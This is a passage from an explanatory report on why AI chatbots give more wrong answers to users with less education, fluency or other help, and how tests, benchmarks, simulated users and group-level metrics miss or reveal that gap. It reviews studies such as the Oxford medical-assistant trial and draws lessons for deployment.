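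| Group | Errors with the professional's account | Errors with the person's own account |
|---|---|---|
| People with other help | 10% | 12% |
| People with no other help | 18% | 30% |

The groups differ by 18 points when the model works from their own accounts and by 8 when it works from the professionals' accounts. Those 8 points reflect harder problems. The other 10 arise because the model handles the second group's descriptions less well. This split depends on the quality of the interviews, though. If a professional misses facts because a client is frightened or has a poor interpreter, the resulting errors will look like the effect of a harder problem.

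## How do tests miss the gap, and what kind of test would find it?

Suppose a chatbot answers 92% of questions correctly for 95% of its users and 60% for the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 90.4% (0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 60). An update raises the larger group's accuracy to 94% and lowers the smaller group's to 55%. The average rises to about 92%, so a developer who checks only the average will release the update, even though it makes the chatbot less accurate for the users it already served worst.

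The smaller group's results barely affect the average. If the original chatbot had answered every question from that group incorrectly, its average would still have been 87.4%. But the errors are spread unevenly. If everyone asks the same number of questions, the smaller group gets 21% of all errors before the update and 28% after it.

A benchmark may miss the decline if experts wrote all its questions and none of them resembles what the smaller group sends. Its score would rise from 92% to 94%. Lou and Shin criticize legal benchmarks for this, and the same criticism applies to a speech test that uses only fluent recordings.

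Averages also hide how consistent a system is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Some of that drop is expected by chance, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time.

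The exam doesn't compare users, so an average of 97% could come from a system that fails everyone 3% of the time or one that always fails the same 3% of people. Only separate results for groups or individuals would show which.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much a test of accuracy can miss when it leaves out the user. They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked what they would do. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the person's life, so participants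 had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each person did up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

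The models also did the task alone, with the full text of each scenario. The table shows, in percent, how often they succeeded alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the scenario to them.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
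| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when working alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using a model. Participants with a model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, not significantly different from the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

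Much of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the difference.

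The rest of the loss came after the models had suggested conditions. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

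Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models nearly always scored higher on these questions than people using the models scored on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios. The benchmark scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios people found difficult.

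The other was a simulation in which GPT-4o played the participants in 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one.

A simulation with inflated scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users did 10 points better on a scenario, real people did too, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for the level of care and −0.17 to −0.01 for the conditions. Each estimate is rough because it rests on only ten scenarios, but all are precise enough to rule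 out a slope close to 1.

The trial shows that tests without users can miss a loss in performance. It doesn't show an error gap between groups, because the researchers chose participants to match the UK's adult population and their main results don't compare people by education or fluency. The loss could well be greater for people with low health literacy, or it could be about the same for everyone.

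The participants weren't ill either. They worked from a written description of the symptoms, which probably made the task easier, but they couldn't notice anything the description left out. A real patient might also be frightened, or take more care over the answer.

All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would also do better. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered a similar trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which has 6,360 participants and includes a comparison between DeepSeek and a search engine. The trial is complete, but the university doesn't seem to have published the results. The size of the loss today will remain unknown until someone publishes a repeat with current models. In its statement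 on the Oxford trial, the Oxford Internet Institute compares testing with "diverse, real users" to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

The Oxford result probably wasn't peculiar to one simulation. This matters because much of the evidence on health literacy and legal advice comes from simulated patients and clients. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. They also often rated the service more favourably.

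An ordinary simulated user is therefore close to the easiest kind of customer to serve, unless researchers instruct it to be vague or withdrawn, as they did in several of the medical and legal studies.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. Participants asked GPT-4o to handle shopping tasks such as changing or returning an order. A task counted as successful only if the model made exactly the right changes and gave all the information the person needed. The US participants were white speakers of standard American English and Black speakers of African American English, with about 40 people in most age groups for each dialect.

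The model succeeded on 45.2% of tasks for US participants overall. This average does not show the gap between speakers of standard English, for whom the model succeeded on 50.6% of tasks, and speakers of African American English, for whom it succeeded on 39.4%. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American English.

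The researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks that simulated users completed 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, so the simulated average was 50%. That almost exactly matched the rate for real speakers of standard English but was nearly 11 points too high for speakers of African American English. The match for standard English was partly luck, because overestimates at some levels of difficulty offset underestimates at others. At a given level of difficulty, the simulated rate was off by an average of 11.7 points for standard English and 20.3 points for African American English.

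The study found a real error gap among real users, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. GPT-4o may have misunderstood some of the messages, or the groups may have differed in how fully they passed on the instructions. The study also can't separate the effects of dialect and race, because every speaker of African American English was Black and every speaker of standard English was white. The smaller differences the researchers found between young adults in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria could have been due to chance. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and a newer model might complete far more of the tasks for everyone.

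To test an improvement to a chatbot, simulated users need to react to the change as real people would, and making them more realistic on average doesn't ensure that. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) points out that a simulation can match how often real people object without reacting as they do when the chatbot changes its behaviour. Suppose a developer makes a medical chatbot ask ten questions instead of three. A simulated patient will answer them all, and accuracy will go up, but some real patients, especially those who find typing hard, will close the window after the fifth.

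### People who never enter the data

Trials with real patients can also leave out the people most likely to get wrong answers. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, where they argue that chatbots aren't yet safe to decide alone how urgently a patient needs care. In one trial, 100 urgent care patients spoke to AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, before their appointments. The patients had to speak English, use a computer instead of a phone and have a single main complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. These precautions were sensible for an early trial, but they make the results weak evidence of how AMIE would do with a patient who has three complaints, little English and only a phone.

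In another study, an AI system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 cases in which the system's confidence passed a set threshold. In the cases that fell short of the threshold, the two agreed 87.0% of the time. The study was also limited to patients who had a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis.

Medical researchers have rarely tested models on real patients. Sivanathan and colleagues cite two reviews that show this. In the first, only 5% of 519 evaluations published up to early 2024 used real patient data. The second searched 4,609 studies up to late 2025 and found 19 randomised trials that used real patient data.

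Usage logs can also miss the gap, because they often cover only the people who finish. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions from 28 weeks in 2025 on Symptomate, a free online symptom checker. All were completed sessions, so the data leave out anyone who didn't understand a question and left. The logs recorded users' age and sex but not their education, so they couldn't show whether people with little schooling left more often.

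The effect of these missing people could be large. In a hypothetical example, 95% of group A and 60% of group B finish their sessions, and 90% of those who finish in each group get a correct answer. A log of finished sessions would show no gap. But of everyone who started, 85.5% of group A finished with a correct answer (0.95 × 0.90), compared with 54% of group B (0.60 × 0.90). Leaving early doesn't always mean the system failed someone, because some people find what they need halfway through or get interrupted. A developer could learn why people leave by recording where they stop and asking a sample of them.

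Some failures leave no record that anyone tried to use the system. Two of the deaf participants in DeVries and colleagues' study often couldn't wake Alexa, so Amazon's logs would probably show little sign of their attempts. The families who couldn't scan the Q'anjob'al flyer and the patients who won't create an account are missing from the logs for the same reason.

Logs can also make an error look like a success. If a tenant believes a wrong answer, thanks the chatbot and leaves, the conversation looks the same as if the answer had been right. User ratings have the same problem, and it is worst for the people least likely to catch errors. Court chatbot audits avoid part of the problem by having reviewers judge the answers, but the reviewers see only what the user typed.

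### Reporting results for each group

The simplest remedy is to publish disaggregated results, with a separate score for each group of users. In the example of the chatbot update, the developer would at least see that one group's score rose from 92% to 94% while the other's fell from 60% to 55%. Choosing the groups is difficult, however. In the shopping study, speakers of African American English aged 55 and over had the lowest success rate, and reporting results by dialect and by age separately would have partly hidden this.

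The groups also need comparable tasks. *DischargeBench* has 320 cases, 20 from each of 16 disease categories, and balances patients' health literacy within each category. If the AI does worse for patients with low health literacy, the reason can't be that their cases came from harder categories. The patients are simulated, so the benchmark is more useful as a model for designing other tests than as evidence about real people.

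A developer who wants a single number can use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy of a system for the group it serves least well. In the example this falls from 60% to 55%, so by this measure the update made the system worse. But worst-group accuracy can suggest a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a system is 90% accurate for each of 20 groups, and testers ask one question of 50 people in each. By chance alone, the worst group will score about 82%, and in a repeat of the test a different group will probably come last. The developer may spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist. Testing the apparent worst group again with new people would reveal this.

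Worst-group accuracy also treats every error as equally harmful. A score weighted by need gives more weight to groups for whom errors are worse:

**weighted accuracy = sum over groups of (share of users × weight × accuracy) ÷ sum over groups of (share of users × weight)**

Each group's weight can be calculated from the same quantities as expected harm. If the smaller group misses three times as many of its errors as the larger group, and each missed error does three times as much harm, its weight is 9 and the larger group's is 1. The update then lowers the weighted score from 81.7% to 81.5%.

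With a weight of 5 instead, the score would have risen from 85.3% to 85.9%. In this example, the smaller group's weight has to exceed 7.6 before its 5-point loss outweighs the larger group's 2-point gain. Reasonable people could disagree about the right weight, and a developer could easily choose one that makes a product look good. Testers should fix the weights before they see the results and also publish each group's score.

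Setting the weights also requires measuring how often people catch errors, which few tests do. Sivanathan and colleagues did so in 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised the staff. Its advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of consultations included a harmful recommendation, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those. A later review confirmed no resulting harm to patients. If trained clinicians at least partly follow harmful advice more than half the time, it would be unwise to assume that patients on their own will catch most of it. But the clinicians may have followed only harmless parts of the advice in some cases, so the 59% isn't quite the rate of missed errors.

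### Giving a model the same problem in different words

Separate scores can show that a gap exists without showing why. Testers can give a model several versions of the same message to find out whether wording or missing facts cause the gap.

For the tenant who asked about her eviction, the first version is her own message. For the second, a lawyer rewrites it in clear legal language without adding any facts, so it still mentions only that she "has been catching up" with her rent. For the third, the lawyer interviews her and adds the $600 payment that the landlord kept. If the model's answer improves with the second version, her wording was the problem. If it improves only with the third, the problem was the missing fact.

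Most of the studies of writing style compared only versions like the first two, and they used software to do the rewriting. Using software is cheap, but it can remove or add facts by accident, as may have happened when researchers rewrote benchmark questions in beginner's English. A person should check that the pairs match. The tester also needs to run each version several times to allow for random variation.

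Testers can also vary how much of the user's account is missing. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. A model recognised that it couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases when the patient's account was complete, and in only 13.8% when the account was 20% complete. A test that used only complete accounts could not have shown this.

Outside researchers can run such tests most easily on models available through a programming interface. Consumer products are harder to test, partly because memory, location and other settings may change the answers. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes an attempt to test consumer health chatbots with simulated profiles that varied in location, beliefs and social circumstances. It concludes that there is still no reliable independent way to examine how these chatbots behave in ordinary use.

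### How many people does a test need?

Paired messages can't show whether somebody understands the answer or notices a mistake, so a complete test also needs people. The number depends mostly on how small a gap the test should be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' accuracies, as proportions. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding one that does. Telling 90% accuracy from 80% requires 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196 people per group.

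If the group of interest is 5% of users, a tester sampling at random needs about 3,900 users to get 196 from that group. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as the gap shrinks.

| Accuracy for the two groups | People needed per group | Random sample needed to include that many from a group that is 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 3,920 |
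| 90% and 85% | 682 | 13,640 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,834 | 76,680 |

The last column somewhat overstates the random sample needed. A random sample of 3,920 would contain about 3,700 people from the larger group, far more than necessary. Because that group's result would be so precise, about 130 people from the smaller group would be enough to detect the 10-point gap, which would require a random sample of about 2,600. But recruiting 196 people from each group directly takes only 392 in total. The tester can still calculate the average for all users by weighting each group's result by its share of users.

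By these figures, the 27 people in the SymptomAI survey who hadn't finished high school were too few to reliably reveal even a 20-point gap. By contrast, a 2-point gap found among hundreds of thousands of users may be statistically solid but too small to matter much.

Having each person ask several questions reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because one person's results tend to be similar. If each participant asks four questions and the correlation between their results is 0.2, the tester needs 1.6 times as many answers (1 + 3 × 0.2) as with one question per person. That means 314 answers from 79 people instead of 196 answers from 196 people. This makes testing more practical for groups that are hard to recruit, such as people with severe dysarthria.

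Comparing two versions of the same message also reduces the sample needed to detect a gap. Suppose a model gets only the professional's version right in 12% of pairs and only the user's own version right in 2%. The gap is again 10 points, but a little over 100 pairs would be enough to detect it, since each message serves as its own comparison.

Where testers recruit participants matters as much as how many they recruit. The Oxford trial and JUSTICE both used Prolific, an online panel, as did the shopping study for its US participants. People on such a panel can already read instructions, type and find their way around a website. To reach people who struggle with these things, testers would have to recruit through places such as clinics, legal aid offices, adult literacy classes and disability organisations, and help them sign up, but not help with the task.

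Testers should also ask each participant where else they could get help, how a wrong answer would harm them and how they would check the answer. Income and education are only rough guides to dependence, because a poor patient may live near a good free clinic, while a well-paid one may be unable to get an appointment.

### What the law requires

Few laws oblige developers to test accuracy by group. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor must compare how often the tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor does not have to measure how often the tool is wrong for each group, or compare results by disability, schooling or language.

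The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to document how accurate each system is for the specific groups it is meant for and, where appropriate, to give this information to the organisations that use it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. The requirement wouldn't cover many of the uses that matter here. Software that marks schoolwork can count as high-risk, but a general chatbot normally doesn't, even if someone asks it about a rash or an eviction.

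## Can a system that errs more for these users still help them?

A higher error rate doesn't show that people are worse off with a system. Someone whose chatbot is wrong a quarter of the time may still do better than if they had waited six weeks for an appointment, searched the web or done nothing. Whether the system helps depends on its net benefit:

**net benefit = outcome with the system − outcome without it**

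Suppose people use a health chatbot to decide whether a symptom needs a doctor. The table uses invented numbers to show how often two groups decide correctly.

| Group | Right decision without the chatbot | Right decision with the chatbot | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a doctor to call | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| People with nobody to ask | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

With the chatbot, people with nobody to ask decide wrongly about four times as often as the others (25% against 6%), but they gain about six times as much from using it. Withdrawing the chatbot because of this error gap would therefore hurt them most. If it worked as well for them as for the others, they would gain 44 percentage points instead of 25.

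Net benefit can also change while the chatbot stays the same, because it depends on what other help is available. Suppose a free nurse helpline opens and leads callers to the right decision 85% of the time. People who previously had nobody to ask are now 10 percentage points less likely to decide correctly if they use the chatbot instead of the helpline. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a doctor's visit because of the AI's answers. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, but these users' alternative to the chatbot was a doctor rather than no help.

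Access to an AI tool may hurt people even though they can ignore its bad suggestions. EIG (2024), a US economic policy organisation, describes an experiment on an online labour market in which half of the new employers interested in posting a job got a first draft written by AI. These employers spent 40% less time writing and were much more likely to post the job, but their posts were much less likely to lead to a hire. The drafts may have drawn in employers who weren't serious about hiring, which would explain part of the difference. The same account mentions research in which people accepted AI suggestions that were worse than what they would have done alone.

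### Who gains most at work?

Much of the best evidence on net benefit comes from workplaces, where employers already record workers' results. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small US businesses by chat. The AI tool, built on GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past support conversations, giving extra weight to the best agents' conversations.

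Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare the change in each agent's output with that of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first and might have favoured stronger workers, but the gains were as large or larger when the researchers adjusted for this.

On average, the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. With the tool, the best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems and got slightly lower ratings. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months'. The most likely explanation is that the tool passed on the habits of good agents, which the best ones already had. Agents seem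 to have kept some of these habits, because when the tool broke down, those who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Some support agents were given an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The weakest agents improved most. The top fifth got lower ratings, and their customers came back more often with the same problem, possibly because the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. Across all agents, customers gave higher ratings but were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days, so ratings alone would have overstated the benefit.

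Support agents at one firm tend to have similar schooling, so these studies reveal little about education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina whose education ranged from a high-school diploma to a postgraduate degree. Participants had to answer an email from a fictional boss by working out what was wrong with a business and proposing a remedy. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

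An AI assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated people and 0.83 for more educated people, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.55 to 0.14. When everyone later answered questions without AI, the less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than the less educated people who hadn't. The more educated group still used the assistant somewhat more effectively, partly because they wrote more detailed prompts.

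Other studies found the opposite, that AI helped stronger performers more. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got business advice from an AI assistant. Average revenues and profits didn't change significantly, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced developers. In a university debating competition, stronger debaters gained more.

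*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for the split. Weaker users caught up when the AI supplied expertise they lacked or did a task it was reliably good at. They fell behind or came to harm when they had to decide which advice to accept, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did. For example, when consultants used GPT-4 on tasks that suited it, the weaker ones improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%. But on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

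### Workers with support and people on their own

By this explanation, a patient or tenant acting alone has more in common with the Kenyan entrepreneurs than with the support agents. The agents' tool was trained on chats like the ones they handled every day, and it made no suggestions on topics where it had too little data, whereas a general chatbot will advise on almost anything. The agents also had a three-hour training session and weekly coaching from a manager, and on average they followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions. When a fix failed, the customer could usually tell them within minutes. A tenant facing her first eviction has no earlier cases to learn from and may not find out the advice was wrong until the hearing.

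The agents also collected the facts, and spent most of their roughly 40-minute chats working out what was wrong. In the Argentine experiment, the researchers loaded the report on the business into the assistant beforehand, so it had all the relevant information even if the participant wrote a poor prompt. Neither study shows what happens when users have to decide which facts to mention, which is where patients and tenants seem to lose the most accuracy. In the Oxford trial, members of the public had to do this, and Bean and colleagues found that those with a model did no better than the control group.

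The less skilled workers were not especially disadvantaged, either. Every support agent had passed a hiring process, and everyone in the Argentine experiment had finished high school and could use a computer. The workplace results probably apply best to a nurse or legal aid worker who uses AI on a client's behalf, since that person can ask questions and check the answer.

### Who notices a wrong answer?

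People often accept an automated answer and discount signs that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Students learning a subject from a chatbot are poorly placed to catch its errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small bonus for reporting mistakes with a button. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who met errors got 25%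 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell further for women and for people who knew little about the subject beforehand. Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which someone who knows nothing about the topic can't do. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true catch rate could be higher than 15%.

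People catch more errors when they know that there are some to find. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students had to find three mistakes in ChatGPT's solution to a problem. Eleven found all three and seven found none. Overall, the students caught 56% of the errors. One student had solved the problem separately, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know what to do next. Users outside a class exercise aren't told how many mistakes an answer contains.

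When an AI is wrong, experts make fewer errors than less experienced people, but they still make many. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the least experienced radiologists were right in 19.8% of cases when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 45.5% for the most experienced. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, 66.0% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5% of the public's. The AI didn't cause all of these errors, because people without AI also got some of the questions wrong, though significantly fewer.

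Evidence on health literacy and age is thin. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people made-up chatbot conversations about common symptoms. Depending on the scenario, between 42% and 77% rejected the wrong advice as inaccurate. They were best at spotting bad advice about heartburn and among the worst with chest pain, where an error could be fatal. Neither age nor health literacy was significantly linked to trust in the advice. But only six participants lacked confidence in understanding health information, and only 19 were 55 or older, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also decided which advice was wrong without consulting a clinician.

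This gap in the evidence matters because people with low health literacy may use chatbots more. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over. Those with inadequate health literacy had more than twice the odds of using ChatGPT for medical advice.

Habit also affects whether people check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people trivia questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants were free to look elsewhere, and the researchers recorded which websites they visited. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their attitude to chatbots than on the answer. People who understood chatbots better were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Using a second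 AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web wasn't.

### Do warnings, sources and stated uncertainty help?

A warning can change what people do without making them better at finding errors. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, told some of 252 Japanese pupils that their maths tutor, a cartoon fox, could make mistakes. Those pupils asked for more hints, but the hints came from the same fox, and their error rate on the problems didn't change. The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure how often pupils would catch one. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

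More evidence supports having the chatbot state its uncertainty. In a follow-up to the statistics experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed doubt. The effects on learning were mixed, which isn't surprising, since constant doubt doesn't show learners which answers to check. Shorter answers helped learners notice faulty logic but didn't lead them to consult other resources more.

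Sources can help lay users catch a model's errors, but explanations may make this harder. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measured how often lay users reached the right answer when the model was wrong. They did so 21.8% of the time with a bare answer, 31.8% with sources, 17.2% with an explanation and 23.1% with both, so adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. Even with sources alone, about two-thirds of responses were wrong.

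Doctors seem to show the opposite effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. The two results may be compatible. A source helps a reader who opens it and finds that it doesn't support the answer. The 35% figure covers wrong answers whose citations appeared to support them, which are likely to be the most convincing errors. People with little schooling may find it harder to tell whether a source supports an answer, but neither study tested this.

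### How many missed errors are too many?

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, even though they relied too much on wrong advice. Changes from wrong to right answers outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one, which implies that roughly 15% of answers improved and 3% got worse.

A low catch rate therefore doesn't rule out a net benefit. Take the extreme case of a user who can't tell good advice from bad. Whenever they disagree with the system, they are equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. For this user:

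**change in accuracy = share of disagreements where the user follows the system × (system's accuracy − user's accuracy alone)**

When the user and the chatbot are both right or both wrong, the chatbot doesn't change the user's accuracy, assuming that two wrong answers don't lead the user to a right one. Suppose a tenant acting alone would choose the right next step 40% of the time, and she follows a chatbot in 80% of the cases where they disagree. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, her accuracy rises by 32 points (0.8 × (80 − 40)), but if it is right 30% of the time, her accuracy falls by 8 points.

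The chatbot's accuracy here means how often it is right when she describes the problem herself. A score of 95% on a law exam doesn't help her if the chatbot is right only 30% of the time when she leaves out the $600 payment.

The people who gain most from a good system can also lose most from a bad one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Much of that gain disappeared when the model's output was biased.

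Net benefit also depends on how harmful each error is, as in the formula for expected harm. Someone with a confident wrong answer may take the wrong dose or send a threatening letter, and end up worse off than if they had done nothing. If they had known they didn't have an answer, they might have waited or kept looking.

### What to compare before deploying a system

Testing the model alone is not enough for a hospital, school or legal aid office. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning by itself, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it. Comparing the model with a professional can also mislead, because many of these users won't see one.

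These organisations need to compare what eventually happens to people who have the system with what happens to similar people who have whatever help they would get without it. They should choose at random who gets the system first. An organisation that doesn't want to deny anyone access can introduce the system to different groups at different times, as the support firm did. It should count everyone offered the system, including those who gave up on it, and report the results separately for the people with the fewest alternatives.

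A hospital could offer a chatbot to some of the patients waiting for an appointment, give the rest the usual leaflet and phone number, and compare how many in each group got the right level of care in time. A school should use a test that students take without AI, because the Turkish tutoring trial showed that practice marks can rise while test marks fall. A legal aid office could give some of the people it has to turn away a chatbot and others its standard self-help guide. It would count how many in each group met their deadlines and kept their homes, because satisfaction ratings can rise even if the chatbot solves no more problems than the guide.

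The organisation should also compare the system with other uses of the money, since a chatbot may be better than a leaflet but worse than another adviser answering the phone. It may need to repeat the comparison, because people's ability to manage without the system can change. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, the rate at which doctors found growths during colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely.

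If people with nobody else to ask get more wrong answers but still end up better off with the system, the office has good reason to offer it while working to reduce the errors. If they end up worse off even though the average client benefits, the office shouldn't leave them to use the system alone.

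## What narrows the gap?

Developers can try to narrow the gap in several ways. Software can reword the user's message, and the model can ask for missing facts. Training can give more weight to people the model serves badly, and the system can step in when a user goes wrong or pass the case to a person. Most of these remedies can also make something else worse. They address different causes, so one that helps with clumsy wording may do nothing about a missing fact.

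### Rewriting the message

*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording a message before the model reads it makes the answers more equal. "Prompt privilege" is the paper's term for the better answers people get when they know how to word a request.

GPT-5.5 reworded questions from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark that Bean and colleagues also used, as three kinds of user might ask them. The researchers told it to keep every clinical fact. The low-literacy version used everyday words and was allowed to be a little vague, as long as the question could still be answered. The expert version put instructions to reason systematically before the original question. GPT-5.4-mini answered each version before and after a tool rewrote it. For example, the tool changed "3 HIV medicines" to "three-drug antiretroviral regimen" and sorted a long case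 history under headings.

| Wording | Accuracy before rewriting (%) | Accuracy after rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 82.6 | – |
| Low literacy | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| Everyday user | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Educated user | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| Expert prompting | 83.4 | 83.9 |

The researchers sum up the differences in a Prompt Equity Score:

**Prompt Equity Score = 1 − (standard deviation of the accuracies ÷ mean accuracy)**

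The standard deviation measures how far the accuracies spread around their mean, so a model that does equally well with every wording scores 1. The score before rewriting was 0.9959. Jin and colleagues don't report a score after rewriting, but for the four versions that were rewritten, the same formula gives 0.9956 before and 0.9977 after. Scores this close to 1 are hard to interpret. A model with 90% accuracy on four wordings and 60% on a fifth would still score about 0.86, and a model with 40% accuracy on all five would get a perfect score.

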